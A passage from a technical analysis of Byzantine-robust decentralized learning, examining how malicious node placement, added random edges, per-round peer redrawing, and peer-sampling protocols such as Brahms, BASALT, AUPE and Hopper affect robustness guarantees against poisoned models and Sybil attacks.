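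The score also leaves out the loss of honest connections when a well-placed node turns malicious, since it measures only how much false information reaches honest nodes. An attacker who wants to keep two groups apart would look for placements that leave the honest subgraph with a low μ2, and these need not be the ones with the highest Φ. He and colleagues note that attackers who can choose their targets may concentrate on the graph's smallest cut.

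### Which attackers can choose their position

Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that the attacker knows the entire graph, that the graph never changes, and that the attacker can take over any five nodes before training starts. This is a sensible worst case when attackers break into existing machines. In practice, attackers can't break into every machine, so the damage should usually fall between the values in the random and optimized columns.

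Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, an attacker inside the network learns how many neighbours each of its own neighbours has, so it can find some of the hubs. On graphs with hubs, this information gives the attacker most of the benefit of the full search without a full map of the network.

Attackers who join from outside add edges to the honest network but don't remove any. He and colleagues used this setup in two of their experiments, building the honest network first and then linking two malicious nodes to randomly chosen honest ones. If every edge has weight 1, the μ2 of the honest subgraph stays the same wherever the newcomers attach, so they can do harm only by raising b. With Metropolis-Hastings weights, each new edge can slightly reduce the weight of existing ones. In the network of two groups of five, two newcomers could not separate the honest nodes the way A1 and B2 did.

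Random assignment is a fair model for newcomers only if the network assigns their neighbours at random and the honest nodes joined first. In a network that links each newcomer to nodes that already have many neighbours, an attacker who joins early can become a hub, and later honest nodes may depend on it to reach one another. In a Sybil attack, the attacker can keep the identities that get useful positions in the graph and abandon the rest. Some systems let participants influence who their neighbours are. In all these cases, worst-case placement is again the safer assumption.

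## Adding random edges to a fixed graph

When honest nodes depend on a few edges to reach one another, an attacker has an easy target, and the obvious repair is to add more edges. He and colleagues end their paper with this advice. Along with ClippedGossip, they recommend adding random edges "to improve the connectivity and robustify the network". They do not prove that this works, and the reasoning behind it needs four things to be true:

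1. A larger spectral gap on the honest subgraph limits the damage that malicious nodes can do.
2. A random edge enlarges that gap.
3. The new edges do not bring in so much malicious weight that they cancel the benefit.
4. Malicious nodes cannot influence where the new edges lead.

The claim about the gap has the best support. ClippedGossip's proven error bound grows with δ_max/γ², and CS+, the clipping rule with a computable radius, has a one-round guarantee when 4b < μ2. Both guarantees improve if connectivity rises while the malicious weight stays the same. The benefit requires a robust rule, because under plain averaging one malicious neighbour can move a node anywhere, however large the gap is. It also depends on how a random edge changes both connectivity and the malicious weight.

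### The published evidence

He and colleagues added one random edge between the two groups of their dumbbell network, where each group is a complete graph of ten nodes and the groups hold different digits. They report that γ rose from 0.0154 to 0.0286. At the higher value, plain gossip halves the slowest-shrinking disagreement in about 24 rounds instead of 45. Plain gossip and ClippedGossip both learned faster with the extra edge.

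The trimmed mean, the geometric median and MOZI stayed at about 50% accuracy because they still discarded the few messages from the other group. All three exceeded 50% when the extra edge was combined with bucketing. The benefit of an edge therefore depends on the aggregation rule, even among honest nodes.

The network had no malicious nodes, so the experiment supports the claim that an edge between honest nodes speeds up learning, but it does not test robustness to attack. The dumbbell graph also makes random edges look unusually effective. Every two nodes in the same group already share an edge, so all 99 missing edges cross the bottleneck, and any edge added at random must cross it too.

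Gaucher and colleagues did include attackers. They built random (Erdős–Rényi) subgraphs of 20 honest nodes, connecting each pair with the same probability p, and tried 12 values of p from about 0.25 to 1. Their text gives every honest node four malicious neighbours, but their table of settings lists three. They ran an averaging task, in which each node started with five random numbers, for 100 rounds with each of six seeds. They also trained on MNIST with one seed. They plot the errors against μ2 but do not discuss the plots.

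At p = 0.25, an honest node has on average 4.75 honest neighbours and four malicious ones. At p = 1, it has 19 honest neighbours, and μ2 is 20. With b = 4, the guarantee for CS+ requires μ2 above 16, which is possible only if every honest node has at least 16 of the 19 possible honest neighbours. Most of the tested graphs must therefore have been outside the guarantee. With b = 3, each honest node would need at least 12 honest neighbours.

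This design varies honest connectivity and keeps the malicious neighbours fixed, which is a sensible way to study the effect of μ2. But a node that adds random edges cannot choose to connect only to honest nodes. If Gaucher and colleagues had also drawn edges to malicious nodes with the same probability p, b would have risen along with μ2.

Random graphs have also done well in a quite different setting, networks of language-model agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that seven agents using its filtering method were about as accurate on a random graph as on complete and specially designed ones.

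### What one edge does

μ2 is the minimum of the ratio Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² / Σ vᵢ². A new edge between two honest nodes adds a nonnegative term to the numerator, so μ2 cannot fall. Shahrivar and colleagues use the same fact in their work on random networks.

To find out how much μ2 can rise, take the old Fiedler vector f, scaled so that its squares sum to 1. Its ratio was μ2 and is now μ2 + w(f_u − f_v)². The new minimum cannot be higher than this, so

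gain in μ2 ≤ w(f_u − f_v)².

When w is small, the gain is almost exactly this amount, unless another pattern of disagreement fades equally slowly. If a bottleneck splits n honest nodes into equal halves, f is close to 1/√n on one side and −1/√n on the other. Adding an edge across the bottleneck gives a gain of about 4w/n, while adding one within either half gives almost no gain.

On the dumbbell with edges of weight 1, 4w/n is 0.2. The actual connectivity, μ2, doubles from 0.17 to 0.34 when the second edge joins two nodes that had no cross edge, but this is still far below the 4 that CS+ requires for one malicious neighbour.

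The average of (f_u − f_v)² over all pairs of honest nodes is 2/(n − 1) on any graph. In a network of 1,000 honest nodes, adding an edge of weight 1 between a random pair therefore raises μ2 by at most 0.002 on average. One edge had a large effect in the published test because the network was small and had a severe bottleneck.

If the new edge connects an honest node to a malicious one, the honest subgraph does not change, so μ2 stays the same. The honest node's malicious weight rises by w, and if that node already had the largest malicious weight in the network, b rises by w too. Under CS+, this increase in b cancels 4w of connectivity. An honest edge across a balanced bottleneck adds only about 4w/n, so offsetting this one malicious edge takes about n such honest edges, or about 20 for the dumbbell.

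Adding random edges does not always raise b this much. An edge to a malicious node leaves b unchanged if the honest node at the other end had fewer malicious neighbours than the honest node with the most. With edges of weight 1, a single malicious node can never raise b above 1, no matter how many neighbours it has.

An honest edge may also have no effect at first under CS+. In the earlier dumbbell example, with one group at 0 and the other at 100, a node that allows for one malicious neighbour starts to move only once it has two neighbours in the other group. Adding one random edge between the groups would therefore not change the honest nodes' values in this example if neither endpoint already had a neighbour in the other group, even though μ2 doubles.

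### When the weights sum to 1

ClippedGossip uses weights that sum to 1 at every node, which makes the effect of a new edge harder to predict. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a new edge can lower the weights of existing edges at both nodes it connects, which can reduce the spectral gap even if both nodes are honest.

For example, a ring of ten honest nodes with edges of weight 1 has a μ2 of 0.382, and adding a single edge anywhere leaves it exactly the same. This is because two different patterns of disagreement fade equally slowly on the ring. For any new edge, some combination of these patterns has equal values at the edge's two ends, so the edge cannot make that combination fade faster.

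With Metropolis-Hastings weights, adding an edge between two opposite nodes of the ring lowers γ from 0.127 to 0.102, because the weights on the four ring edges that meet its endpoints drop from 1/3 to 1/4. In the Laplacian form, the new edge raises μ_max from 4 to 4.86, so nodes have to take smaller steps, and μ2/μ_max also falls, from 0.095 to 0.079.

Adding more edges reverses this loss. Connecting all five pairs of opposite nodes raises γ to 0.345, almost three times its original value. So it is reasonable to claim that adding many random edges enlarges the gap, but adding a single edge can shrink it.

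Weights that sum to 1 also help, because new honest neighbours dilute the influence of malicious ones. If k of node i's dᵢ neighbours are malicious, their total weight is at most k/(dᵢ + 1). For a node with two honest neighbours and one malicious one, this limit is 1/4. Adding three honest neighbours lowers it to 1/7, whereas adding one malicious neighbour instead raises it to 2/5.

The trade-off is easier to accept when the gap is very small. In the published dumbbell test, γ² grew by a factor of 3.4, so the ratio δ_max/γ² would have improved even if the malicious weight had tripled. If a node inside a group had one malicious neighbour, with weight 1/11, and gained a second, its malicious weight would rise to 2/12, an increase by a factor of only 1.8. But if no honest node had a malicious neighbour before, adding any malicious edge raises the proven residual from zero to a positive value.

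### Adding many random edges

Suppose a share β of all participants is malicious and a node adds k neighbours at random from a large network. If it had d neighbours before, a of them malicious, the average malicious share of its new neighbourhood is

(a + βk)/(d + k),

which approaches β as k grows. The table compares two nodes in a network where 10% of participants are malicious. One node starts with two honest and two malicious neighbours, the other with four neighbours it has good reason to trust.

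| Random neighbours added | Malicious share, exposed node | Malicious share, node with trusted neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% |
| 16 | 18% | 8% |
| 96 | 11.6% | 9.6% |

Random edges thus even out the risk between nodes. The exposed node gains a lot, while the node with trusted neighbours loses some protection. That node may still benefit overall if the honest network was badly connected, because its trusted neighbours could not pass on information that never reached them. Random edges also make positions in the graph more alike, so an attacker gains less from choosing where to attack.

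We can calculate how adding random edges changes the CS+ guarantee for any starting graph. Let H be the number of honest nodes and B the number of malicious ones. In the starting graph, the honest subgraph has algebraic connectivity m₀, and the honest node with the most malicious neighbours has b₀ of them. All edges have weight 1, and we add each missing edge with probability p.

On average, the weights of the new honest subgraph are a mixture of the old graph, with share 1 − p, and the complete graph, with share p. In the complete graph, every pattern of disagreement has eigenvalue H, so the μ2 of this mixture is exactly (1 − p)m₀ + pH. Individual random graphs do no better than that on average, because each has its own weakest pattern. Meanwhile, the node that had b₀ malicious neighbours now has (1 − p)b₀ + pB on average, and b is at least as large. Therefore

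average of (μ2 − 4b) ≤ (1 − p)(m₀ − 4b₀) + p(H − 4B).

CS+ needs the margin μ2 − 4b to be positive. The first term on the right is the margin of the original network, and the second is the margin of the complete graph. That second margin, H − 4B, is positive only if fewer than one fifth of all nodes are malicious. Suppose more than one fifth are malicious. If the original network fails the condition, the average margin is negative for every p, so adding random edges can't be relied on to secure the guarantee, though a particular random draw could still meet the condition. If the original network meets the condition, adding enough random edges will make it fail.

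Below one fifth, the complete graph meets the condition, so a network that keeps adding edges must eventually meet it too. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the average margin, and the margin of a sparse random graph can be well below that limit. Replacing 4b with 2b in the same calculation gives the one-third threshold for guarantees that use only μ2 and b.

### One malicious node at the bridge

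The figures in this example and the next are new calculations using the CS+ condition, not results from published experiments. The starting network is the one in He and colleagues' impossibility proof. It has two complete groups of ten honest nodes each, one edge between the groups, and one malicious node with an edge to each group. Because b is 1, a guarantee based on μ2 and b needs μ2 above 2, and CS+ needs it above 4.

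If every node has k neighbours in the other group, for a k of up to 5, μ2 is 2k, as in Gaucher and colleagues' network of interchangeable groups. This gives:

| Honest edges between the groups | μ2 | Above 2b = 2? | Above 4b = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in total | 0.17 | No | No |
| 2 in total, with no shared ends | 0.34 | No | No |
| 1 per node (10 in total) | 2 | No | No |
| 2 per node (20 in total) | 4 | Yes | No |
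| 3 per node (30 in total) | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Adding random edges works here. The malicious node cannot raise b above 1, so every cross edge between honest nodes is a net gain, and random edges to the malicious node do not make this condition harder to meet. Of the 117 pairs of nodes not yet joined by an edge, 99 are pairs of honest nodes in different groups. However, random edges are spread less evenly than those in the table. With M cross edges, μ2 is at most M/5, so CS+ requires at least 21 cross edges, and more if they are spread unevenly.

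The CS+ condition for many rounds, b < μ2²/(16μ_max), is much stricter. With evenly spread edges, it holds only if every node has edges to at least nine of the ten nodes in the other group, which makes the honest subgraph almost complete.

The local rule needs many extra edges because it does not use a map of the network. Nodes that know the whole graph could manage with far fewer. A second honest edge creates a third route between the groups, and if the three routes share no nodes, a majority vote over them defeats one malicious node.

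### Seven malicious nodes among 27

The second example again has 20 honest nodes, but now seven malicious ones, or 26% of the network. The CS+ condition fails even on the complete graph, where μ2 is 20 and 4b is 28. With 20 honest nodes, the complete graph satisfies the condition for at most four malicious nodes. Since 26% is still below the one-third limit, a better rule might tolerate seven.

Random edges can do harm here. Suppose the honest nodes start as two complete groups of ten with three cross edges per node, so μ2 is 6. Each malicious node has just one honest neighbour, and no two share the same one. Then b is 1 and the network passes, with 6 against 4. The table shows what happens on average as the network adds a share p of its missing edges:

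| Share of missing edges added | μ2, at most | 4b, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 13 | 16 |
| 100% | 20 | 28 |

The honest nodes become better connected at every step, but the average margin is negative beyond 20%. An operator who watched only μ2 or the spectral gap would think the network was becoming safer. In practice the margin probably turns negative earlier, since seven honest nodes start with a malicious neighbour and b depends on the honest node with the most malicious neighbours in each draw.

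### The unluckiest neighbourhood

In larger networks too, some honest nodes can have far more malicious neighbours than the average. Suppose 1,000 honest nodes each have 20 random neighbours and 10% of participants are malicious. An honest node has two malicious neighbours on average, but about two of the 1,000 nodes have seven or more. With b = 7, CS+ requires μ2 above 28. Honest nodes have only 18 honest neighbours on average, and μ2 can hardly exceed that number, so the condition fails even though the malicious share is half the permitted 20%.

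The more random neighbours a node has, the less likely its share of malicious neighbours is to be far from the expected share, β. If a node has d random neighbours, the chance that more than twice the expected number βd are malicious is at most e^(−βd/3), by the Chernoff bound. With n honest nodes, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most n times as large. Shahrivar and colleagues use the same two steps to bound the largest number of neighbours any node has in a random network.

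When β = 10%, d above 30 ln(100n) is enough to keep the total chance below 1%. This is about 345 neighbours for 1,000 honest nodes and 553 for a million. The bound is loose, so fewer neighbours would do, but d must still grow with log n. If d stays fixed, about nβᵈ honest nodes have only malicious neighbours, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the network. For example, if a million honest nodes have six random neighbours each, on average one of them has only malicious neighbours.

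These nodes matter most when the aim is a guarantee for the whole network. Since b is a maximum, one surrounded node can break the CS+ condition for every node, even if the others would train a good model. He and colleagues suspect that their theorem could use an average of the malicious weights instead of the maximum. That would strengthen the case for adding random edges, but they leave this for future work.

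### How robust random graphs are

Trimming rules such as W-MSR need a graph that is r-robust, with r = 2F + 1 for up to F malicious neighbours. Zhao, Yağan and Gligor (2014), in *On the Strengths of Connectivity and Robustness in General Random Intersection Graphs*, build on a result by Zhang and Sundaram about when random graphs have this property. For n nodes and a fixed r, the threshold for the probability of each edge is

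p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n.

If the actual probability is this threshold plus x/n, the chance that the graph is r-robust approaches 1 when x goes to infinity as n grows, and 0 when x goes to negative infinity.

For 1,000 nodes and F = 1, r is 3 and the threshold is an average of about 10.8 neighbours per node. For F = 2, the threshold is about 14.6. The formula describes very large graphs, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

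The same formula is the threshold for every node to have at least r neighbours. This is surprising because the earlier examples were only 1-robust, even though each node had many neighbours and there were many separate paths between nodes. Random edges rarely produce the bottlenecks that limited those examples. As a random graph gets denser, the last obstacle to r-robustness is typically a single node with too few neighbours.

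Shahrivar and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks that already have groups. They take k groups of n nodes each and add an edge between every two nodes in different groups with probability p. The threshold at which this guarantees r-robustness is the one above divided by k − 1, regardless of the edges inside the groups. For two groups, the random edges between them are therefore enough, even if neither group has internal edges.

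They also show that once the average number of cross neighbours exceeds ln n by some constant factor, both μ2 and the largest possible r grow in proportion to np. Below that level, some nodes may have no cross neighbours, so any guarantee must depend on the groups' internal edges. These results are the strongest general support for the claim that many random edges repair a bottleneck.

But these results don't limit how many malicious neighbours an honest node has. In the example with 1,000 nodes and F = 1, suppose 10% of the nodes are malicious. An honest node with about 10.8 random neighbours has about 1.1 malicious ones on average, and 29% of honest nodes have at least two. The graph may well be 3-robust, but W-MSR with F = 1 has no guarantee because it also assumes that each honest node has at most one malicious neighbour. Adding edges never reduces r, but it can raise the F that the network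 needs.

A random graph does better if every node gets the same number of neighbours. With an average of seven neighbours among 1,000 nodes, independent random edges leave about one node with none, and then μ2 is zero. A random regular graph, drawn from all graphs in which each node has exactly d neighbours, avoids this. Friedman's theorem implies that for large n its μ2 is almost certainly close to or above

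d − 2√(d − 1).

By the Alon–Boppana bound, no large graph with d neighbours per node can do noticeably better, so random regular graphs are close to optimal. If the honest subgraph is of this kind, CS+ tolerates the following:

| Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Malicious neighbours covered | Malicious share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 17 | 9 | 2 | 10.5% |
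| 50 | 36 | 8 | 13.8% |
| 101 | 81 | 20 | 16.5% |

Even near-optimal sparse graphs thus tolerate much less than one fifth, and their tolerance approaches that limit only slowly as they get denser. The table also somewhat overstates the tolerance of a real network. If malicious nodes are part of the random regular graph, removing them leaves some honest nodes with fewer honest neighbours than others, which lowers μ2.

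### Who is at the other end

All these calculations assume that a new edge is equally likely to lead to any participant. If malicious nodes are 10% of the network but attract 25% of the new edges, the malicious share of a growing neighbourhood at first moves towards 25%, which is too high for CS+. An attacker could attract extra edges by answering connection requests faster than honest nodes, by recommending other malicious nodes to those seeking neighbours, or by running many false identities (a Sybil attack). He et al. set Sybil attacks aside as an important but separate problem. In an open network, where nobody controls who joins, their advice is safe only if that problem is solved.

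## Drawing new random neighbours each round

On a fixed random graph, an honest node that happens to get several malicious neighbours keeps them until training ends. If all nodes draw new neighbours every round, it keeps them for only one round. Suppose 10 of 100 nodes are malicious and each node has 15 random neighbours, so an honest node has 1.5 malicious neighbours on average. On a fixed graph, about four of the 90 honest nodes have four or more malicious neighbours in every round. With redrawing, each honest node has that many in about 8 of 200 rounds on average.

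Bottlenecks don't last either. If each node in the dumbbell graph's two groups of ten picks one partner at random from the whole network every round, the chance that nobody picks a partner from the other group in a given round is about 3 in 10 million. Because the graph keeps changing, an attacker has no lasting cut to occupy and no fixed Fiedler vector to push along.

But redrawing also exposes nodes that were safe by chance on the fixed graph, where about 16 of the 90 honest nodes have no malicious neighbours. After 30 rounds of redrawing, most honest nodes have had all ten malicious nodes as neighbours.

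*Epidemic Learning* (De Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) studies redrawing neighbours each round in a network without attackers. In each round, a node trains on its own data, sends its model to s random nodes and averages the models it receives with its own. In a test with 96 nodes training on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 rounds, the models reached 65.3% accuracy with redrawn neighbours, 63.4% on a fixed random graph and 61.8% on a fixed graph whose two parts were joined by only two edges. The method assumes that any node can contact any other, which rules out many sensor networks.

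### Why nodes should pull

In Epidemic Learning, the sender chooses which nodes receive its model, so a malicious node can ignore the limit of s recipients and send to everyone. In the network of 100 nodes with s = 15, an honest node receives about 13.5 honest models per round. If all ten malicious nodes send to everyone, 43% of the models it receives are malicious, and this rises to 69% with s = 5.

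De Vos and colleagues suggest that a busy node could stop accepting models after the first k. That evens out the load among honest nodes, but attackers who send early could fill the quota.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* reverses the direction. Each node asks s random peers for their models, so a malicious node can only answer the nodes that ask it. On average, 10% of the models that an honest node pulls are malicious, however many messages the attackers try to send. The method also works if the attackers control different nodes in each round.

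Malicious nodes can still answer late or not at all. If every honest node replies promptly, a node can stop waiting after a set time without missing any honest replies. But if honest nodes can also be slow, the waiting node cannot distinguish them from malicious ones, and the paper does not resolve this case.

### One round of the pull-based method

Each honest node does the following in every round:

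1. It computes a gradient on a small sample of its own data and updates its momentum.
2. It moves its parameters a small step against the momentum.
3. It picks s peers at random from all the other nodes and pulls their current models.
4. It combines the s + 1 models, including its own, with a robust aggregation rule and adopts the result.

In the experiments, the rule in step 4 had two parts. The node first replaced each model with the average of the models closest to it, which pulls the honest models together. It then took a trimmed mean of each parameter.

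Drawing new random neighbours each round differs from gossip on a fixed graph even without attackers. If all nodes are honest and simply average 16 random models out of 100, the squared disagreement falls to about 5% of its previous value in one round. This holds on average for every pattern of disagreement, so none fades especially slowly. But node A may pull from B when B does not pull from A, so the overall average drifts a little. The expected squared shift is only about 0.05% of the squared disagreement.

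### The effective adversarial fraction

A trimming rule needs to know how many malicious models to allow for. On average there are 1.5 in the example, but some draws will contain more. The paper defines b̂ as a number of malicious peers that, with high probability, no honest node exceeds in any round of training. The effective adversarial fraction is

b̂/(s + 1),

the largest share of malicious models that the rule has to withstand. It must be below one half, since otherwise the honest models might not be in the majority.

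To find b̂ for 90 honest nodes and 200 rounds, one counts 90 × 200 = 18,000 draws. In each, a node takes 15 of the 99 other nodes, of which ten are malicious. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the chances:

| Malicious peers in a draw | Chance per draw | Expected number in 18,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4.2% | 760 |
| 5 or more | 0.66% | 119 |
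| 6 or more | 0.066% | 12 |
| 7 or more | 0.0041% | 0.73 |
| 8 or more | 0.00015% | 0.026 |

Some node is quite likely to draw seven malicious peers at some point during training, but the chance that any node draws eight is less than 3%. So b̂ is 7 and the effective adversarial fraction is 7/16, or 0.44, although only a tenth of the nodes are malicious.

The number of rounds matters as well as the number of nodes. With 20,000 rounds instead of 200, one would expect two or three draws to include eight or more malicious peers, and the fraction would reach one half. Longer training therefore requires more pulls per round.

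The required number of pulls per node, s, grows only logarithmically with the number of draws. In the paper's simulation of a network of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, 30 pulls per node were enough to keep an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. By direct calculation, the probability of this outcome is about 94%.

### What the proof covers

The paper proves that the average squared gradient falls to a residual of order

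(b̂ + 1)ζ²/(s + 1),

where ζ² is again the data heterogeneity. Neither γ nor μ2 appears in this expression, because there is no fixed graph.

However, the proof covers only malicious shares much smaller than the limit of one half, because it requires an accurate aggregation rule. For any s + 1 − b̂ of the models, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most κ times their variance, where κ is a constant below 1/6.

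No rule can achieve this when b̂ is 7 and s + 1 is 16. Suppose nine of the 16 models hold 0 and seven hold 1. The seven could all be malicious, in which case the honest models agree and the rule must return 0. But seven of the nine models holding 0 could be malicious instead. The honest average is then 7/9 and the honest variance is 14/81. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 49/81, which is 3.5 times the variance, so κ is at least 3.5.

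The same argument for other values shows that κ is at least b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), so κ can be below 1/6 only if the effective adversarial fraction is below 1/8. With 10% malicious nodes in a network of 100,000, getting below 1/8 takes thousands of pulls per round instead of 30. The logarithmic growth still holds, but no guarantee has been proven for the small samples used in the experiments.

### Tests against fixed random graphs

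The experiments suggest that the method works well beyond the proven range. On MNIST, it reached high accuracy with 10 malicious nodes out of 100 and with 6 out of 30, using 15 pulls per round in both cases. On CIFAR-10, with 3 malicious nodes out of 20, six pulls per round gave close to 75% accuracy, about as good as pulling from all 19 other nodes. The effective adversarial fractions ranged from 0.375 to 0.44. Each setting used two or three random seeds. Before choosing their replies to a node, the malicious nodes could see which honest models it had received.

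The paper also compared the method with three rules on fixed graphs: CS+, ClippedGossip with its adaptive radius, and the rule that drops the largest differences. To keep communication equal, each fixed graph had ns/2 edges. Each edge carries two models per round, so the network sends ns models, the same total as when n nodes pull s models each. Each graph started as a random tree connecting all nodes, then gained random edges until it had ns/2.

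Unlike in earlier tests by He and colleagues and by Gaucher and colleagues, these graphs included the malicious nodes from the start. This is closer to a network adding random edges without knowing which nodes are malicious, although some honest subgraphs may have been too weakly connected for the fixed-graph guarantees to apply.

Under both the ALIE and dissensus attacks on MNIST, the pull-based method was more accurate, and its advantage was largest on the sparsest graphs. Its least accurate honest node was also consistently more accurate. This fits the theory, because a sparse fixed graph leaves some nodes badly placed throughout training. The paper plots these accuracies but does not give their numerical values.

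The fixed-graph rules also need a limit on malicious neighbours, and the paper set it to b̂, which probably favoured the pull-based method. For 100 nodes and s = 15, the limit would be 7, so CS+ would clip at the 14th-largest of about 15 distances and nodes would hardly learn from their neighbours. But b̂ allows for the worst of 18,000 draws, whereas a fixed graph has only 90 honest neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood with the most malicious nodes rarely has more than six and often has four or five. A lower limit might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

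The limit would have to be higher, though, if attackers chose their positions in the network. In the worst case, all ten could be neighbours of the same honest node, so CS+ would have to allow for ten malicious neighbours. Positions don't matter when every node draws new peers each round, as long as the draws are fair.

### How attackers corrupt the draw

In a large network, no node has a complete and current list of participants, so each keeps a short list of peers and updates it by exchanging identifiers with others. This process is called peer sampling, and malicious nodes can take part in it too.

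Malicious nodes announce themselves to as many nodes as possible, and when an honest node asks for their peer lists, they return only the identifiers of malicious nodes. As the honest node's list fills up with these, it contacts malicious nodes more often and receives still more of them. Eventually its list may contain only malicious nodes, and the attackers then control all the information it receives about the network. This is known as an eclipse attack. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) designed *GRANITE* for training in which malicious nodes attack peer sampling to spread more poisoned models.

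Brahms, a peer-sampling protocol from 2008, is the starting point for much of the work on this problem. Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère (2026), in *AUPE*, describe its four defences:

1. Announcing oneself costs something, such as solving a small computational puzzle, so attackers cannot flood all nodes at once.
2. A node that receives more announcements than expected leaves its list unchanged for that round.
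3. Each list takes a fixed share of its entries from announcements, from other nodes' lists and from the node's own history.
4. The history is a fair sample of all the identifiers the node has ever received.

The fourth defence relies on hash functions, which turn each identifier into a number that looks random. Every slot in the history has its own hash function and keeps the identifier with the lowest number so far. Within a slot, an identifier gets the same number each time it arrives, so sending it repeatedly does not improve its chances of being kept.

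*BASALT* (Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) uses this method for the whole list. To keep the list changing, a node regularly gives some slots new hash functions. It also counts how often each peer on its list appears in other nodes' messages and contacts the least frequent ones first, so identifiers that attackers advertise heavily lose influence.

Let β be the malicious share of the network and L the malicious share of an honest node's list. Auvolat and colleagues assume that every honest node has already received all the malicious identifiers. Leaving out the counting mechanism, they find that L settles where

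(1 − L)(L − β) = ρβ(1 − β)n/(2v²).

Here n is the number of nodes, v the length of the list and ρ the number of slots a node renews per exchange. With 10,000 nodes, 10% of them malicious, lists of 160 and one renewal per exchange, L is 12%. To keep L the same in a larger network, v must grow in proportion to √n.

Pull-based training needs many fresh peers, and the formula gives a limit on how fast a node can get them. With the same values, the highest possible ρ is about 11. At ρ = 15, the equation has no solution, and malicious identifiers take over the lists. A node that needs 15 new peers per training round must therefore exchange identifiers more than once per round or keep a longer list.

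### The malicious share at which protection declines

Mukam and colleagues compared these protocols in simulations of 10,000 nodes with lists of 160. In their own protocol, AUPE, which they first presented in 2024, each node also counts how often each identifier arrives. It accepts an identifier with a probability equal to the lowest count of any identifier divided by that identifier's count. If the rarest identifier has arrived 5 times and another has arrived 50 times, the node accepts the second with a probability of 10%.

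When 26% of the network was malicious, malicious nodes made up 77% of the entries on honest nodes' lists under Brahms and 46% under AUPE. BASALT did worse than both once more than 24% of the network was malicious, with malicious nodes making up over 90% of entries.

BASALT's formula can agree with that last result, depending on where L starts. When β is 26%, the formula has one solution at an L of 31% and another at about 95%. L settles at 31% if it starts below the higher solution, and rises to 100% if it starts above it. If each node first knows 160 random identifiers, about 118 of them honest, and then receives all 2,600 malicious ones, L starts at 96%, just high enough to rise. With this starting list, the formula predicts collapse from a β of about 24%, the same value as in the simulations. The match may be partly luck, because the starting list is an assumption and the formula leaves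 out the counting mechanism. Still, it suggests that a new node's first list of peers matters a great deal.

AUPE works better if some nodes run on trusted hardware that attackers cannot tamper with. These nodes secretly recognise one another and pool their counts. When less than 24% of the network was malicious, this version reduced the malicious share of peer lists by up to 60% compared with Brahms. The improvement shrank as the malicious share of the network rose further, and disappeared when it reached 40%.

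Attackers can exploit counting by following the rules at first. *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere, 2026) simulated 1,000 nodes with lists of 20, and the malicious nodes followed the rules for 10,000 rounds. By then an honest node had received each identifier about 200 times. If malicious identifiers then start to arrive ten times as often as honest ones, their counts rise by 100, to 300, while honest counts rise by 10, to 210. The ratio is still only 1.4, so AUPE hardly reacts. With 20% malicious nodes, the malicious share of AUPE's lists jumped to about 68%.

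Hopper halves all its counts whenever its small memory fills up, so older behaviour carries less weight and the counts adapt within a few hundred rounds. The second column of the table gives the average malicious share of honest nodes' lists under Hopper after the delayed attack. The last two columns use these shares to calculate the chance that a single draw of 15 peers in pull-based training contains at least eight malicious ones, assuming each peer is drawn independently from a large network.

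| Malicious share of the network | Malicious share of peer lists | Chance of 8 or more, fair draws | Chance of 8 or more, draws from these lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 26% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 47% | 5% | 41% |
| 40% | 70% | 21% | 95% |

At 20%, a node can compensate for the biased lists by pulling from more peers. At 30%, it would need very many pulls, because the malicious share of the lists is close to one half. At 40%, extra pulls make things worse, since most of the added models are malicious. Longer peer lists might help, as they do in BASALT. Mukam and colleagues did not measure the effect on training and leave that to future work.

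### When identities are free

All these percentages exclude Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates new participants at will. If the attacker behind ten malicious nodes adds 900 identities to a network of 90 honest nodes, the malicious share rises from 10% to 91%. Fair sampling then favours the attacker, because it gives every identity the same chance of being chosen. AUPE and Hopper both assume that this attack does not occur and rely on another mechanism, such as computational puzzles, to make identities hard to create.

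Auvolat and colleagues rely on the cost of obtaining internet addresses to limit attackers. Sampling uniformly over addresses would favour an organisation that owns millions of them, so BASALT first picks a random large block of addresses, then a random smaller block within it, and then a random address within that. An attacker therefore gains little from owning a thousand addresses in the same small block.

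They calculated the effect for an attack by the largest internet provider in their data, which had about 106 million active addresses. With 1,000 honest nodes, uniform sampling would pick the attacker more than 99.99% of the time, while sampling by blocks would pick it 21% of the time. Sampling by blocks would pick it 10% of the time with 10,000 honest nodes and 47% of the time with 100.

A live test of BASALT added 100 nodes from a single small IP address block to a cryptocurrency network, where they made up 18.8% of all nodes. BASALT picked them 1.13% of the time when it sampled by address block, and 17.5% of the time when it did not.

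The defence works less well against a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), because the computers' addresses are spread out like those of ordinary users. It also treats honest nodes unequally, because BASALT picks a node that is alone in its address block more often than one that shares its block with many others. The pull-based method, in contrast, assumes that every honest node is equally likely to be picked. In training with BASALT, 50 hospitals on the same network would have less influence on the model than 50 hospitals on separate networks.

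### Using trust between people

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) instead use a graph in which an edge means that two people know and trust each other. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and connect them to one another, but each edge to a real person requires that person's trust. So millions of fake identities may connect to real people through only a few edges, called attack edges.

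To decide whether to accept a stranger, a node starts random walks from its own position in the graph, the stranger does the same, and the node accepts the stranger if the walks meet. Few edges, called attack edges, connect honest nodes to fake identities, so walks from honest nodes mostly stay among honest nodes and often meet. Walks from fake identities can reach honest nodes only through the attack edges, so few fakes are accepted, however many exist. With n honest nodes, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n log n fakes per attack edge, and SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log n.

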